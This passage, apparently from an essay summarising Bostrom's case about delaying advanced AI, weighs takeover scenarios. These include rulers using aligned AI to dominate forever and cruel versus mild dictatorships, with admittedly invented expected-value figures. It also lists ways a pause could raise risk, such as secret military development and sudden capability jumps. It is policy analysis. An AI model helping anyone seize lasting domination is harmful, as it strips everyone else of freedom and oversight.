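*L* might indeed be high. Cousin_it, who doubted that an absolute ruler would reform himself, complained that Bostrom considers only long life and extinction, and overlooks the possibility that rulers will use an aligned AI to dominate everyone else forever. Another commenter answered that nobody would need servants once machines did everything better. Cousin_it replied that rulers want to feel superior, and that this desire has often had ugly results and has little to do with economics.

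A small chance of such a ruler can matter more than a large chance of a mild one. Suppose 95% of takeovers led to a comfortable dictatorship with an *L* of 0.1, and 5% led to cruelty with an *L* of 20. The average would be about 1.1, so a delay would be worth slightly more than if every takeover cancelled the whole benefit. The 20 is invented, and people who disagree about how much happiness can make up for extreme suffering would choose very different numbers. Someone who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for it would reject the gamble, whatever the death rate.

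### If delay makes things worse

Delay could also raise the risk. If a year's delay raised it from 23% to 24%, people now alive would be worse off both from the deaths in the meantime and from the greater danger afterwards. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for building now. Bostrom lists several ways a delay could increase the risk. A pause that exempted national security would move the work into the armed forces, where fewer people could see it and a coup would be easier. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, AI could also advance suddenly once it ended, giving people less time to adapt.

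He would rather have a leading developer slow down on its own and use up its lead, because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up. An international ban might never end. He compares the people in charge to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. Even patient officials might keep postponing the date, since most would be neither very old nor very ill and could wait another decade. By the time they were old, younger officials with the same reasons to wait would have replaced them.
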